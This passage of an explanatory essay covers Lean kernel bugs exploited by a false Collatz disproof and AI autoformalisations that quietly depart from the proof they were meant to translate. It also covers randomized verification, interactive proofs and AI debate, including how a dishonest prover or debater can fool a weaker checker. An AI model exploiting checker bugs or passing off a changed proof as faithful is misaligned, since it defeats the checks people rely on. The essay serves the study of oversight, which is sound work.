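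In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traced the failure to two unrelated bugs. The official kernel did not check one part of certain definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but the copy in question was a week old and lacked a different check that had since been added. The proof was constructed so that the part the official kernel skipped contained an expression that the old copy of nanoda wrongly accepted. An up-to-date copy would have rejected it.

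Comparator gave no protection, according to Lean's release notes (2026). It can isolate a proof from the computer and check that the proof's statement matches the challenge, but it relies on the kernels to tell valid proofs from invalid ones.

Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had based that part of the code on the official version. Its agreement with the official kernel on that part was no better evidence than a follower's agreement with the guru in Goldman's example. There was also a long-running attempt to prove the Lean4lean kernel correct, but the proof had not yet reached the faulty part. De Moura thinks finishing it would have exposed the bug.

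Nobody knows whether the AI system that helped Kumar had read about the nanoda bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that it had. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO suggested another explanation, that AI models had recently become good enough to find such bugs. Some evidence supports this. Only days earlier, Patrick Hulin had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a different kernel bug. According to Lean's earlier release notes (2026), that bug did not affect the comparator route. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught.

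Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had soundness bugs too. In 2026, it became possible to find such bugs faster. For years, the users of proof assistants were mostly people trying to prove theorems, and a bug in a rarely used part of the kernel could remain harmless because no honest proof triggered it. Lean's kernel had accepted millions of correct lines in Mathlib, but checking correct proofs doesn't test whether the kernel rejects false ones. The developers have since added the Collatz exploit to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of tests for kernels.

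### Repairs and verified kernels

The Lean team first repaired the official kernel and added a stricter version of the missing check. They then made nanoda run by default on the public comparator website and began following its updates daily, so that users would not rely on an outdated copy again.

Some people proposed restricting the programming features through which the false proof had reached the kernel. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could bypass those features by writing the stored proof files directly. He is right that the kernel has to reject a bad proof wherever it comes from. If a checker is safe only when another program filters its input, the user must trust that program too.

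In October the developers released a version of Lean with a command that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox, and with four kernels besides the official one, two of them new. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes con-leche as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The kernel can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

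"Consistent" here means that any definitions and proofs con-leche accepts have a model in set theory. A model interprets each type as a set and each expression as a member of the set for its type. `False` corresponds to the empty set, so no model can contain a proof of it. If the theorem about con-leche is right, no sequence of definitions can lead its checking algorithm to accept a contradiction.

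The theorem assumes that set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Most mathematicians accept set theory, and a contradiction in it would cause far more trouble than a mistaken proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

A more awkward assumption is that the official kernel, which had been wrong in July, checked con-leche's consistency proof correctly. If that proof exploited an undiscovered bug in the kernel, con-leche could be unsound despite the proof, so citing con-leche as evidence that the official kernel can be trusted would be circular.

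The consistency proof still adds a good deal. Without it, the user has to hope that the official kernel has no bug that *any* submitted proof could exploit, including a proof made by a system that searches for such bugs. The consistency proof reduces this to trusting that the official kernel checked one particular proof correctly. People can study that proof at leisure and run it through other kernels, and whoever submits a theorem later cannot influence it. For the kernel to accept a flawed consistency proof, the flaw would also have to trigger a kernel bug. The known July bugs were triggered only when a program sent the kernel unusual definitions that Lean's normal front end would have stopped, which an ordinary mistake in a long proof is unlikely to do.

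Trying to prove a kernel consistent also tests it. Someone who tries to prove that every accepted definition has a model must consider each kind of definition, and a missing check shows up as a step they cannot prove. Unlike running examples, this covers cases that nobody has thought to try.

But a theorem about con-leche's source code does not guarantee that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies. De Moura grants that Lean's compiler or runtime, the supporting code that runs with every Lean program, may still have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and proved with a tool called Aeneas that the translation follows the same algorithm. The result, con-ron, depends on a different compiler and runtime. De Moura expected a proof for lean4lean within a few months, which would be valuable because lean4lean follows the official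 kernel closely.

The joint statement on the Riemann proof goes slightly too far when it describes con-leche and con-ron as coming with a formal proof that they "cannot accept a false proof". The algorithm cannot, given set theory and a correct consistency proof. The programs can if a compiler or a computer fails. (ENTER.CO also credits nanoda with a proof of this kind, but it has none.)

### When the prover looks for bugs

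In July, one proof exploited two different bugs, one in the official kernel and one in nanoda. People often defend the use of several kernels on the grounds that, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* puts it, a bug in one version "is unlikely to be present in another". That is probably true, but a proof can still exploit a different bug in each kernel.

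The argument works for honest mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two independently written kernels has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious bug, and that an honest but mistaken proof happens to trigger such a bug once in a million times. A given mistaken proof then gets past one kernel with probability

*0.1 × 0.000001 = 0.0000001,*

or one in ten million, and past both with probability one in a hundred trillion.

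Now suppose that the prover can find any bug that exists and can fit the two together in one proof. How rarely an honest proof would trigger a bug no longer matters. The prover succeeds whenever both kernels have one, with probability

*0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01,*

or one in a hundred. The second kernel still makes the user ten times safer, but not ten million times safer. After July, 10 per cent also looks too low for the kernels as they were then, since people found several bugs in the official one within weeks of looking with good tools.

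More kernels help for the same reason. If each of five independent kernels has a 10 per cent chance of containing an exploitable bug, a prover that could find every bug would fool all five once in 100,000 times. If one of the five is a copy of another, as lean4lean partly is, the figure rises to one in 10,000. These are upper limits for independent kernels, because a prover often can't exploit bugs in different kernels with a single proof. An exploit for one kernel usually contains something that another will detect, and nanoda detected all the mistakes that Selsam's search found.

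De Moura's case for con-ron has the same weakness as the newspaper argument. He thinks a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime is very unlikely to also be in Rust's. But a determined prover could use a different bug in each, if a single proof could trigger both. This is harder than the Collatz exploit, because compilers and runtimes have many more users than proof kernels, and because the prover can only exploit bugs that affect the few operations the kernel performs. Still, agreement between con-leche and con-ron does not guarantee that a proof is correct.

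Claude found the Riemann proof and also wrote con-leche, one of the programs that checked it, along with con-leche's consistency proof. A blind spot that affected both the proof and the checker could matter if nobody else had looked. But Breitner supervised the work on con-leche, and a different author, Chris Bailey, wrote the checker nanoda in another language. Nanoda is slower and has no such consistency proof, but because it was written separately, its acceptance of the Riemann proof is stronger evidence than those drawbacks might suggest.

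For the Riemann proof to be a fake of the July kind, it would need to exploit a bug in the official kernel that was still unknown in November, another in nanoda, and a fault in the consistency proof or the compiled code of con-leche and con-ron. The same file would have to trigger all of these, at the same step or in steps that each checker wrongly accepts. The mathematics is also evidence against a fake. According to International Business Times, early reviewers say that a core idea of the proof is to apply methods from the Weil conjectures, a set of results about equations over finite number systems, to the ordinary integers. A file that proves `False` doesn't need number theory. A mostly genuine proof could conceivably exploit a bug at one hard step, so the reviewers' impression can't replace the checkers, but it makes the simplest kind of fake very unlikely. Sutherland's "approximately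 zero" seems fair, given how many separate things would have to go wrong.

That confidence depends on running several kernels on the whole proof, which may get harder as proofs grow. Mathlib has about 2.5 million lines, the Riemann proof has 17 million, and the repository for the general Courtade–Kumar theorem has more than 50 million. Some Lean users are already proposing libraries of over a billion lines. De Moura warns that the current way of exporting proofs to external kernels does not scale to developments of that size. He wants smaller export files, and checkers that can recheck only what has changed. Until those exist, the largest proofs may have been checked by the fewest independent kernels.

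## Does the machine-checked theorem say what people think it says?

A kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement matches the English sentence it is meant to express. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks an AI system to formalise "there are infinitely many odd numbers", and it writes "there are infinitely many prime numbers" by mistake. Lean will accept a correct proof of the statement about primes and report no error.

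Someone who understands both mathematics and the proof checker's formal language has to compare the formal statement of the theorem with the ordinary one. This is feasible for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement takes only four lines, even if the proof is 17 million lines long.

### The Riemann hypothesis in four lines

Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* quotes the definition in Mathlib. It has four lines, joined by arrows that mean "implies", so a reader can take it as one long "if":

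1. `∀ (s : ℂ), riemannZeta s = 0`: *for every complex number s, if the zeta function is 0 at s,*
2. `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)`: *and s is not −2, −4, −6 or any later negative even number,* (Lean's natural numbers start at 0. If they started at 1, as in many textbooks, this line would leave out −2. The zeta function is 0 there, so the whole statement would be false.)
3. `s ≠ 1`: *and s is not 1,*
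4. `s.re = 1 / 2`: *then the real part of s is 1/2.* (The real part is a real number, so Lean reads "1 / 2" as a half. Between natural numbers it would round the answer down to 0.)

That leaves `riemannZeta`. Textbooks introduce the zeta function as the sum

*ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,*

which converges only when the real part of *s* is greater than 1. The hypothesis is about values of *s* where it does not converge, and Lean gives a sum that does not converge the value 0. If Mathlib had defined the zeta function by this sum alone, ζ(1/4) would be 0, and a student could "disprove the Riemann hypothesis" in a few lines.

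Mathlib's actual definition has three steps. It uses an integral to construct a function Λ₀ that is differentiable everywhere, then subtracts 1/*s* and 1/(1 − *s*) to get a function Λ, and finally divides Λ(*s*) by π^(−*s*/2) Γ(*s*/2), where Γ is a function that extends factorials to complex numbers. It sets ζ(0) to −1/2 separately. The true zeta function has no value at *s* = 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value at every input. Lean treats 1/0 as 0, so the formula gives about −0.98 there. Since that is not 0, the third line of the statement excludes nothing, but without it the reader would have to work this out.

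Few people could tell by looking at these steps that they produce Riemann's function, but two theorems in Mathlib's *Definition of the Riemann zeta function* show that they do. The first is that `riemannZeta` equals the textbook sum wherever the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and the second is that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard result in complex analysis, only one function has both properties. A reader who accepts these theorems therefore has to trust only Lean's definitions of complex numbers, powers, infinite sums and derivatives, which people use throughout the library for other purposes.

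There is another way to test the statement. MathWorld's *Riemann Hypothesis* gives an equivalent claim, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, that does not mention the zeta function. Let σ(*n*) be the sum of all divisors of *n*, and let *Hₙ* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. The claim is that for every *n* from 1 upwards,

*σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) ln(Hₙ).*

For *n* = 12, the left side of Lagarias's inequality is 28 and the right side is about 28.3. A Lean proof that his claim is equivalent to Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis would be good evidence that the statement is the right one, because a mistake in the definition of the zeta function would very probably break the equivalence.

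Mathlib's definition also gives known results. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* lists Lean proofs of several, including ζ(2) = π²/6 and Euler's formula for the zeta function as a product over the primes. By December 2025 the mathematician Elliot Glazer considered the statement "thoroughly scrutinized". Alpöge's proof appeared eleven months later, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit it.

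### A wrong proof that became a right one

Until recently people translated proofs into Lean by hand, work that *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) calls "excruciatingly tedious". Hales's Flyspeck project took more than a decade. AI systems can now translate ordinary mathematical text into a formal language, which is called autoformalisation. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra formalised a 166-page proof in 17 hours.

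Bastounis and colleagues point out that the same word is used for two quite different tasks. In the first, an AI system receives a theorem already stated correctly in Lean, along with a written proof, and has to produce a Lean proof. It succeeds if Lean accepts the result. In the second, the system has to translate a whole text so that every definition, lemma and argument keeps its meaning, and Lean cannot check whether it has done so.

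Their simplest example is the theorem that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra this argument:

*p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and both factors are non-negative, so p(x) ≥ 0.*

The factorisation is wrong because it gives −1 at *x* = 0, while *p*(0) is 1. The factor *x* − 1 is also negative for every *x* below 1. When asked to write the argument as a Lean proof, the model returned one that used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted it. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the argument the model was supposed to translate was still wrong. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might conclude that the original argument was right.

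The model can also change a correct argument. When the team gave it a valid proof about symmetric matrices that began with a change of basis, it left out that step and used a shorter argument.

This happens because the system revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks only whether the code proves the theorem. If the written proof contains an error that matters, the system can succeed only by departing from that proof.

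### Four derivatives or five

The proof that OpenAI formalised in 17 hours is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a smooth force can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speed in a finite time. The company published the paper and a Lean proof on 8 September. Four weeks later, Bastounis and colleagues showed that the two do not match.

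Their main example is Lemma 8.6 of the paper. It concerns functions on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. Let *N* be the operation that takes a function to its rate of change in one fixed direction, and let *N*⁻¹ be the operation that recovers the function, with average value 0, from that rate of change. A gentle function *F* may give a much rougher *N*⁻¹*F*, and the lemma limits how rough it can be. Write ‖*F*‖ᵣ for the largest size reached by *F* or any of its derivatives up to order *r*. Then the two versions are:

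- paper: *‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄*
- Lean code: *‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅*

Here *C* and *K* are constants that may depend on *m* but not on *F*. The paper uses four extra derivatives of *F* to control *m* derivatives of the output, and the code uses five. The paper's bound implies the code's, because allowing more derivatives can only make the right-hand side larger. The reverse does not hold, so Lean has checked a weaker lemma than the one in the paper.

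Both versions come from splitting *F* into waves. With four extra derivatives, a wave of frequency *k* contributes at most a constant times 1/|*k*|³ to the output, and with five, 1/|*k*|⁴. In two dimensions the sum over all waves converges for any power above 2, so both arguments work. The paper's stronger bound therefore seems to be correct, although Lean has not checked it.

A second, more fundamental mismatch is in the bound on a term that involves pressure, which the paper needs in order to show that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the difference between the two velocities, while the code's also depends on the gradient of that difference. The paper's proof cites a theorem from the literature, while the code uses a different argument that doesn't need it.

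Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true, and object only to treating the code as evidence for the paper's argument. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI confirmed the mismatch, and that finding it took two weeks of detailed checking. The company said its models might have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code reflects a real solution.

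OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and two valid proofs would be better evidence than one. But a reader who assumes the paper is machine-checked could still be misled. If she wants to apply Lemma 8.6 to a function with only *m* + 4 derivatives, she has to check the paper's argument herself, because the Lean version does not cover that case. The mathematician Timothy Chow had predicted this difficulty in the discussion that began with Rute's *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025). He thought it much harder to confirm that Lean code matches a lemma in a preprint than to confirm that it matches a famous conjecture, which many people have already formalised and discussed.

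AI can also help find mismatches. When asked about Lemma 8.6, GPT-6 Astra located the discrepancy in under three and a half minutes. But the question named the lemma and said the team suspected a mistranslation, so this does not show how well the model would have searched the paper without those hints.

### What has to be faithful

Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the mismatch between the lemmas in the paper and those in the code. The kernel has checked that the final statement follows from the lemmas in the code. Only the final statement and every definition it depends on have to be faithful.

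On 25 November a group led by Sernau released a rewrite of the Riemann proof in 76,149 lines of code, MathWorld reports, and Sutherland checked it against the same five theorem statements as the original. Nearly all the code had changed, but anyone who had already studied the statements did not have to study them again.

Some formal statements need more study than others. A theorem about fluids requires definitions of velocity, pressure, smoothness and finite energy, and a mistake in any of them could change its meaning. For example, the Navier–Stokes theorem would be far easier to prove if the definition of a smooth force required smoothness only before the breakdown, because an author could then make the force grow without limit. OpenAI says that avoiding this was the technical challenge, so a reader of the formal statement should check, among other things, that it requires the force to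 be smooth at the breakdown too.

### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of translation. They imagine a textbook that contains a passage like this:

*Let n be the least natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. Let r = 1/(n + 1). Clearly (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.*

The algebra is trivial, but the passage assumes that *n* exists. If the equation is *x* + *y* = *n*, it has a solution for every *n*, namely *x* = *n* and *y* = 0, so there is no *n* without a solution and *r* is undefined. Lean's function for the least member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation makes *n* equal to 0 and *r* equal to 1, and Lean accepts the algebra.

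On their account, a faithful translator has to refuse the passage when *n* does not exist. It must therefore be able to find out whether *n* exists, for any equation the textbook might contain. Now suppose it has a magic device that solves the halting problem:

1. For a given *n*, the translator writes a program that searches for a solution and stops if it finds one. It asks the device whether the program will ever stop, and so learns whether that *n* has a solution.
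2. It does this for *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If some *n* has no solution, it will get there eventually.
3. If every *n* has a solution, it will go on forever without being able to say so.

This shows only that the obvious method fails, but Bastounis and colleagues prove that every method does once the equations may have nine or more unknowns besides *n*. The statement "there is an *n* such that no *x* is a solution" has the same form as the denial of the twin prime conjecture, "there is a number beyond which no pair of twin primes exists". The problem gets harder without limit as definitions alternate more often between "there is" and "for every".

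The theorem is correct, but it depends on a demanding idea of translation. A person can translate "the present king of France is bald" into German without finding out whether France has a king. A Lean translator can similarly write "*if* there is a least such *n*, then …", which keeps the assumption and makes it visible. Lean also has a function that returns the least number with a property only after the user has proved that such a number exists. A translation that used this function would correctly fail to compile if there were no such number.

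The theorem applies to people as well as machines, since nobody has a method for deciding all such questions either. Mathematicians still translate textbooks, because authors rarely define a number whose existence is an open problem and usually prove that a number exists before they use it. A worst-case theorem rules out a translator that is right about every possible text, but it gives no estimate of how often a translator will be wrong about the texts people actually write.

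Experience so far is discouraging. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, and claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in one of them. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user who went through that book, could not find a single statement without a fatal error. Another user, Brian Nugent, found that the parts of an algebraic geometry book that had succeeded seemed to be exactly those that Mathlib already contained. These are individual readers' comments on particular books, not a measured error rate. But Meta had used other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful, and those systems missed errors that readers found quickly.

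People could measure the false-pass rate of such a checker by planting mistranslations, much as the LIGO team planted a signal. They could take statements that experts have vetted, change "odd" to "prime" or drop a condition, and count how many altered statements the checker accepts.

### Theorem, paper and announcement

OpenAI had released ten other mathematical results on 1 August 2026, each with a chapter of explanation and a Lean proof. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined what human reviewers had established about them. Their audit, which nobody has refereed, distinguishes three things:

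- the **formal theorem**, which is the statement in Lean;
- the **published theorem**, which is the statement that the paper makes and argues for;
- the **advertised achievement**, which is what people say the result amounts to.

The formal and published theorems match if they mean the same thing. Whether the claims made about the published theorem are justified also depends on its scope, earlier work and who should get the credit, and a proof checker has no information about these. For example, reviewers of the chapter on the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers, thought the proofs were very probably right but had reservations about originality because the general methods were already well known.

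The distinction also applies to the Navier–Stokes result. The official prize problem allows a smooth external force, so the theorem counts as a solution but leaves open whether a fluid can break down without one. Readers of a headline about solving Navier–Stokes could easily miss that. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* also describes the published documents as narrower than the announcement.

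Reviewers can misread a theorem as well. The sixth chapter is about games that two players play many times at once, and one step has the condition

*average of P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) > δ.*

*Wᵢ* means that the players win round *i*, and *W_D* means that they have won a certain set *D* of other rounds. The bar over *Wᵢ* means "not", so the condition is that the players are fairly likely to *lose* a typical remaining round. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, which changed "lose" to "win". In an early audit, reviewers including the Sienickis accused OpenAI of getting the condition backwards. Their objection made sense for the altered formula and could have supported a counterexample to that formula. They withdrew the objection after they looked at the typeset page.

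Lean code is less vulnerable to this kind of accident, because "not" is an ordinary character in a text file, and comparator would flag a copy of the statement that had lost it. But a formal refutation still depends on translation. MathWorld describes a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo that proposed a different proof of a generalised Riemann hypothesis. Critics reported Lean-checked counterexamples to some of its intermediate statements, which count against the draft only if the critics translated those statements faithfully.

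The audit's 10 September version recorded 18 assessments of the ten chapters, and no confirmed serious error in a main result had survived. But three chapters had only one assessment each, and some assessments checked constants or the structure of the argument without working through every estimate. The Sienickis' summary is also not an outside judgement, because they organised the reviews and wrote some of them. They disclose this, along with their use of generative AI to help write the audit.

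The main reservation is about the eighth chapter, which proves an inequality for the volume of certain convex shapes. One reviewer asked for minor revisions. Another asked for major ones because several steps were too compressed to check, but gave no counterexample. Another mathematician later determined when the two sides of the inequality are equal, but this does not confirm that the inequality holds. Lean has accepted a formal version of the theorem, so if the formal statement matches the chapter's, the theorem is true even if the written proof has a gap. The reviewers' doubts would then affect only readers who rely on the written proof.

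## How can a weaker checker test the claims of a stronger machine?

A proof kernel is much simpler than the AI system that found the proof, but it still has to check every line. For some claims, a checker can do far less work and still catch a false one almost every time. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found an early example in the 1970s, a test that checks the product of two matrices (tables of numbers) without repeating the multiplication.

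### Freivalds's test

To multiply two matrices A and B, one combines each row of A with each column of B. Take

*A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]* and *B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]],*

where each inner bracket is a row. The bottom right entry of the product is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, and the whole product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Suppose that a powerful but unreliable machine instead reports

*C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]].*

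The checker does not know the right answer. It proceeds as follows:

1. It tosses a coin for each column to get a list *r* of zeros and ones, such as (0, 1).
2. It multiplies B by *r* and then A by the result. B times (0, 1) is (6, 8), and A times (6, 8) is (22, 50).
3. It multiplies C by *r*, which gives (22, 51).
4. It rejects C if the two results differ.

A correct product passes every time, because multiplying by B and then by A has the same effect as multiplying by their product. For the false product, there are four possible lists:

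| *r* | B*r* | A(B*r*) | C*r* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

Two of the four lists expose the error, and for matrices of any size, at least half of the possible lists do. If C has a wrong entry in some column, changing only a list's number for that column, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, shifts A(B*r*) and C*r* by different amounts. The two therefore can't agree both before and after the change, so at least one list in each such pair exposes the error.

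A false product therefore passes one round with a probability of at most one half. With new coin tosses each time, it passes 20 rounds with a probability of at most

*(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,*

or about one in a million. For matrices as small as these, 20 rounds take longer than redoing the sum. But for matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the school method of multiplying needs a trillion multiplications, while 20 rounds of the test need at most six billion.

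This false-pass rate follows from a proof, so people don't have to estimate it by planting errors. It holds for every wrong matrix, including one an adversary designed to pass the test, as long as the adversary can't predict the coin tosses. If the adversary could predict that the list would be (1, 0) every time, it could put any numbers in the second column of C undetected.

### Interactive proofs

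In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced a general theory of such tests. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power, which may lie, tries to convince a verifier with limited power by answering its questions. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, and no prover must be able to convince it of a false one except with a small probability.

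In a familiar illustration, a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look the same to her. A friend says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, he can always answer correctly, but if they don't, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. A run of 20 correct answers therefore gives her strong evidence of a difference she cannot see.

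Around 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to check sums with far too many terms for the verifier to add up. The sum-check protocol also works on small sums, where the steps are easy to follow. Take

*g(x, y) = 1 + x + 2y + 3xy,*

and add up its values when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The four values are 1, 2, 3 and 7, so the sum is 13. A dishonest prover claims that it is 14.

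1. The verifier asks for a formula in *x* alone that already adds together the cases *y* = 0 and *y* = 1. The true formula is 4 + 5*x*, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 13, which would expose the lie. The prover sends 4 + 6*x*, whose values add up to 14.
2. The verifier picks a random number for *x*, say 10. The prover's formula gives 64, so he now has to defend the claim that *g*(10, 0) + *g*(10, 1) = 64. The true figure is 54.
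3. The verifier asks for a formula in *y*, with *x* fixed at 10. The true one is 11 + 32*y*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 54. The prover needs 64 and sends 11 + 42*y*.
4. The verifier picks a random number for *y*, say 7. The prover's formula gives 305. The verifier works out *g*(10, 7) itself, gets 235 and rejects the claim.

If the prover claims a false sum, it must also give a false formula. This goes undetected only if the false formula and the true one agree at the number the verifier picks at random. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the verifier picks from a thousand numbers, the prover's chance of escaping detection is at most 1/1,000 at each step, or 1/500 over both steps. With 100 variables, the sum has more than 10³⁰ terms, but the verifier still needs only 100 such steps and one calculation of its own.

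Many claims can take this form. For the Pythagorean triples, each number has a variable that is 1 if the number is red and 0 if it is blue. The factor 1 − *x*₃*x*₄*x*₅ is 0 when 3, 4 and 5 are all red and 1 otherwise, and a similar factor is 0 when all three are blue. The product of the factors for all triples is 1 for a successful colouring and 0 for any other. Adding up this product over all colourings of the numbers to 7,825 gives the number of successful colourings, and the theorem is that this number is 0. A verifier could check that in 7,825 steps, without a 200-terabyte file.

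The theory keeps the verifier's work small by allowing the prover unlimited computation, but nobody knows a feasible way to compute the formulas the prover would have to send. The first formula alone is a sum over 2⁷⁸²⁴ colourings, and the shortcuts that Heule's program used to rule out colourings do not compute that sum.

With that allowance, Adi Shamir proved, interactive proofs can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A written proof might have to list a reply to everything the opponent could do. With an interactive proof, a verifier that could never read such a list can still become almost certain of the answer.

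Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed interactive proofs that let a server, such as one run by a company selling computing time, run a computation for a client and then prove that the result is right. The honest prover, which they call a "muggle", needs only a feasible amount of time, and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input.

### Proofs that a checker can sample

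A different approach is to rewrite the proof so that the checker doesn't have to read all of it. Sampling an ordinary proof is nearly useless. If just one of Alpöge's 17,374,215 lines were bad, someone who read 100 lines at random would find it about once in 174,000 attempts.

Babai, Fortnow and colleagues began *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (1991) with two proofs too large for one person to check, those of the four-colour theorem and the classification of finite simple groups. They showed that a computer can turn any formal proof into a "transparent proof", which a checker can test by reading it at a small number of random places. The transparent proof is somewhat longer than the original, but the time to check it grows only as a power of the logarithm of its length. Even the logarithm of the number of particles in the visible universe is below 300.

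The rewriting relies on the same fact as the sum-check protocol, that two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. It replaces the text with the values of polynomials at a great many points, so a mistake in one line of the original affects a large part of the new version. Computer scientists soon strengthened this result into the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proof"), under which a checker can achieve 99 per cent accuracy by reading a fixed number of letters, however long the proof is.

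Babai and colleagues also considered computers, writing that "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers" with untrusted software and hardware. Unlike a rerun, their checker would catch a wrong result whatever caused it. People would only have to trust the checker, which is small enough to examine closely and is the same for every problem.

They set two conditions that matter for any such scheme. The first is that the statement of the theorem has to be in an error-correcting code, which spreads each small change over many symbols. Without the code, a checker that reads only a few places would not notice a one-word change to a long statement, such as "odd" to "prime", and would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The code protects a statement against later alteration, but people still have to make sure that the original means what they intended.

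The second condition is that the prover must not adapt the proof to the questions. A transparent proof can be so long that it is easier to supply a program that computes any requested digit. A dishonest prover could supply a program whose answers depend on earlier questions. To detect this, the checker questions one copy of the program, then picks one of those questions at random and puts it to a second copy that has been asked nothing else. The checker repeats this procedure several times and rejects the proof if the two copies ever give different answers to the same question.

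*Checking Computations* appeared when these methods were still theoretical. *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them*, a later survey in *Communications of the ACM*, describes them as nearly practical. Someone who runs a proof assistant's kernel on a 61.5-gigabyte file, for example, could publish a certificate that the kernel accepted it, and a phone might then check the certificate. These methods establish that a machine ran a program faithfully, but the program may still be wrong. In July 2026, a valid certificate would have confirmed that Lean's kernel had accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

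### Debate before a human judge

All these results need a claim precise enough to turn into a calculation. "This drug is safe for children" is not precise enough, because it gives a verifier no formula to evaluate at a random point. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method for claims in ordinary language. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

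"AI safety via debate" draws an analogy with complexity theory. A judge with limited time who reads one party's argument can settle questions in NP, the class in which a "yes" answer has a short certificate. If the judge instead watches two perfect players argue, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which Shamir showed is also the class that interactive proofs can settle. Interactive proofs use random questions to find weak points in an argument, but the debate judge needs no coin tosses because the opponent finds them.

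*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates debate between two systems before a judge with the example of a large change to a computer program. The first system writes the new code. The second objects that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the second objects to one step, where the code calls a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation is for a different version than the one in use. The judge can look up the version number without understanding any of the code.

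*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a judge has to read to check a computation made of simple yes-or-no steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. At least one step must be wrong if Alice is lying, and none is if she is honest. If there are 2²⁰ steps, about a million, naming one takes 20 binary digits. The judge reads 23 digits in total: those 20, the result of the disputed step and the two values it depends on. A thousand times as many steps would add only ten digits.

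### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob can win this game only if he can find the wrong step. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real systems don't, so a dishonest debater can make an argument whose wrong step the other debater can't find. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had appeared in experiments on debate.

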